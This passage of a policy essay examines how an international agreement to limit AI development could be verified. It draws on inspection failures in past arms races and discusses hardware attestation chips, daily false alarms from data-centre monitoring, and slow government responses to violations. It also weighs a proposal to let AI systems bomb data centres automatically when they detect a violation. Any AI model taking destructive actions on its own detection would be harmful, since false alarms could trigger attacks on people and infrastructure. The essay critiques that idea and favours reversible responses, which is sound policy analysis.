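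If inspections also help the monitoring side win a war, that side must keep enough of the savings to make attacking unattractive, which leaves less to offer the other side. If it must keep 0.05 of the savings for every ten percentage points of detection, the required chance of detection rises to 59%. If it must keep 0.1, no level of inspection works, because any inspections strong enough to prevent cheating would also invite an attack.

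Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

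Plan A would require more than any of these. Each country would show its rival exactly where its data centres were and make sure the rival could destroy them. The AI Futures Project treats this vulnerability as the source of stability, but the states in Coe and Vaynman's cases refused to accept it. Chips that prove only one specific fact would reduce the problem. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the owner always knows what it is proving and can refuse, so a developer could show that it had not trained a forbidden model without revealing how its permitted ones work.

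States sometimes accept intrusive inspections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that new leaders or domestic unrest can create enough uncertainty about a rival to make an agreement possible. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. This suggests that opportunities for an AI agreement may be brief, and that the monitoring technology should be ready before they arise.

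### Alarms and hesitation

Fast monitoring also produces false alarms that governments have little time to check. If inspectors watch 1,000 data centres, and each has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm on any day, the inspectors will get about one false alarm a day. Officials would soon start waiting for more evidence, which could give a violator time to finish.

Governments may hesitate even when the evidence is good. In a 2026 paper, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, writes that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and often keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. For example, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not withdraw until 2019. That five-year delay was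 tolerable when the violation involved a few battalions of missiles, but a response that slow would be useless against an AI project that needed two weeks.

Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the danger grows, so that they bomb data centres when they detect a violation. That would remove human hesitation but make every false alarm far more dangerous. Even if such a system had a 0.01% chance of attacking by mistake on any given day, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be about 31%.

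An automatic response that can be reversed would be much safer. Under Plan A, a country could withhold the codes that keep its rival's chips running while officials examined the evidence, and resume them if the alarm proved false. A day's interruption could still be very expensive for an economy that depended on the chips, and a hostile government could invent alarms to cause one. But withholding the codes would give both sides time to investigate before anyone had to decide whether to destroy anything.
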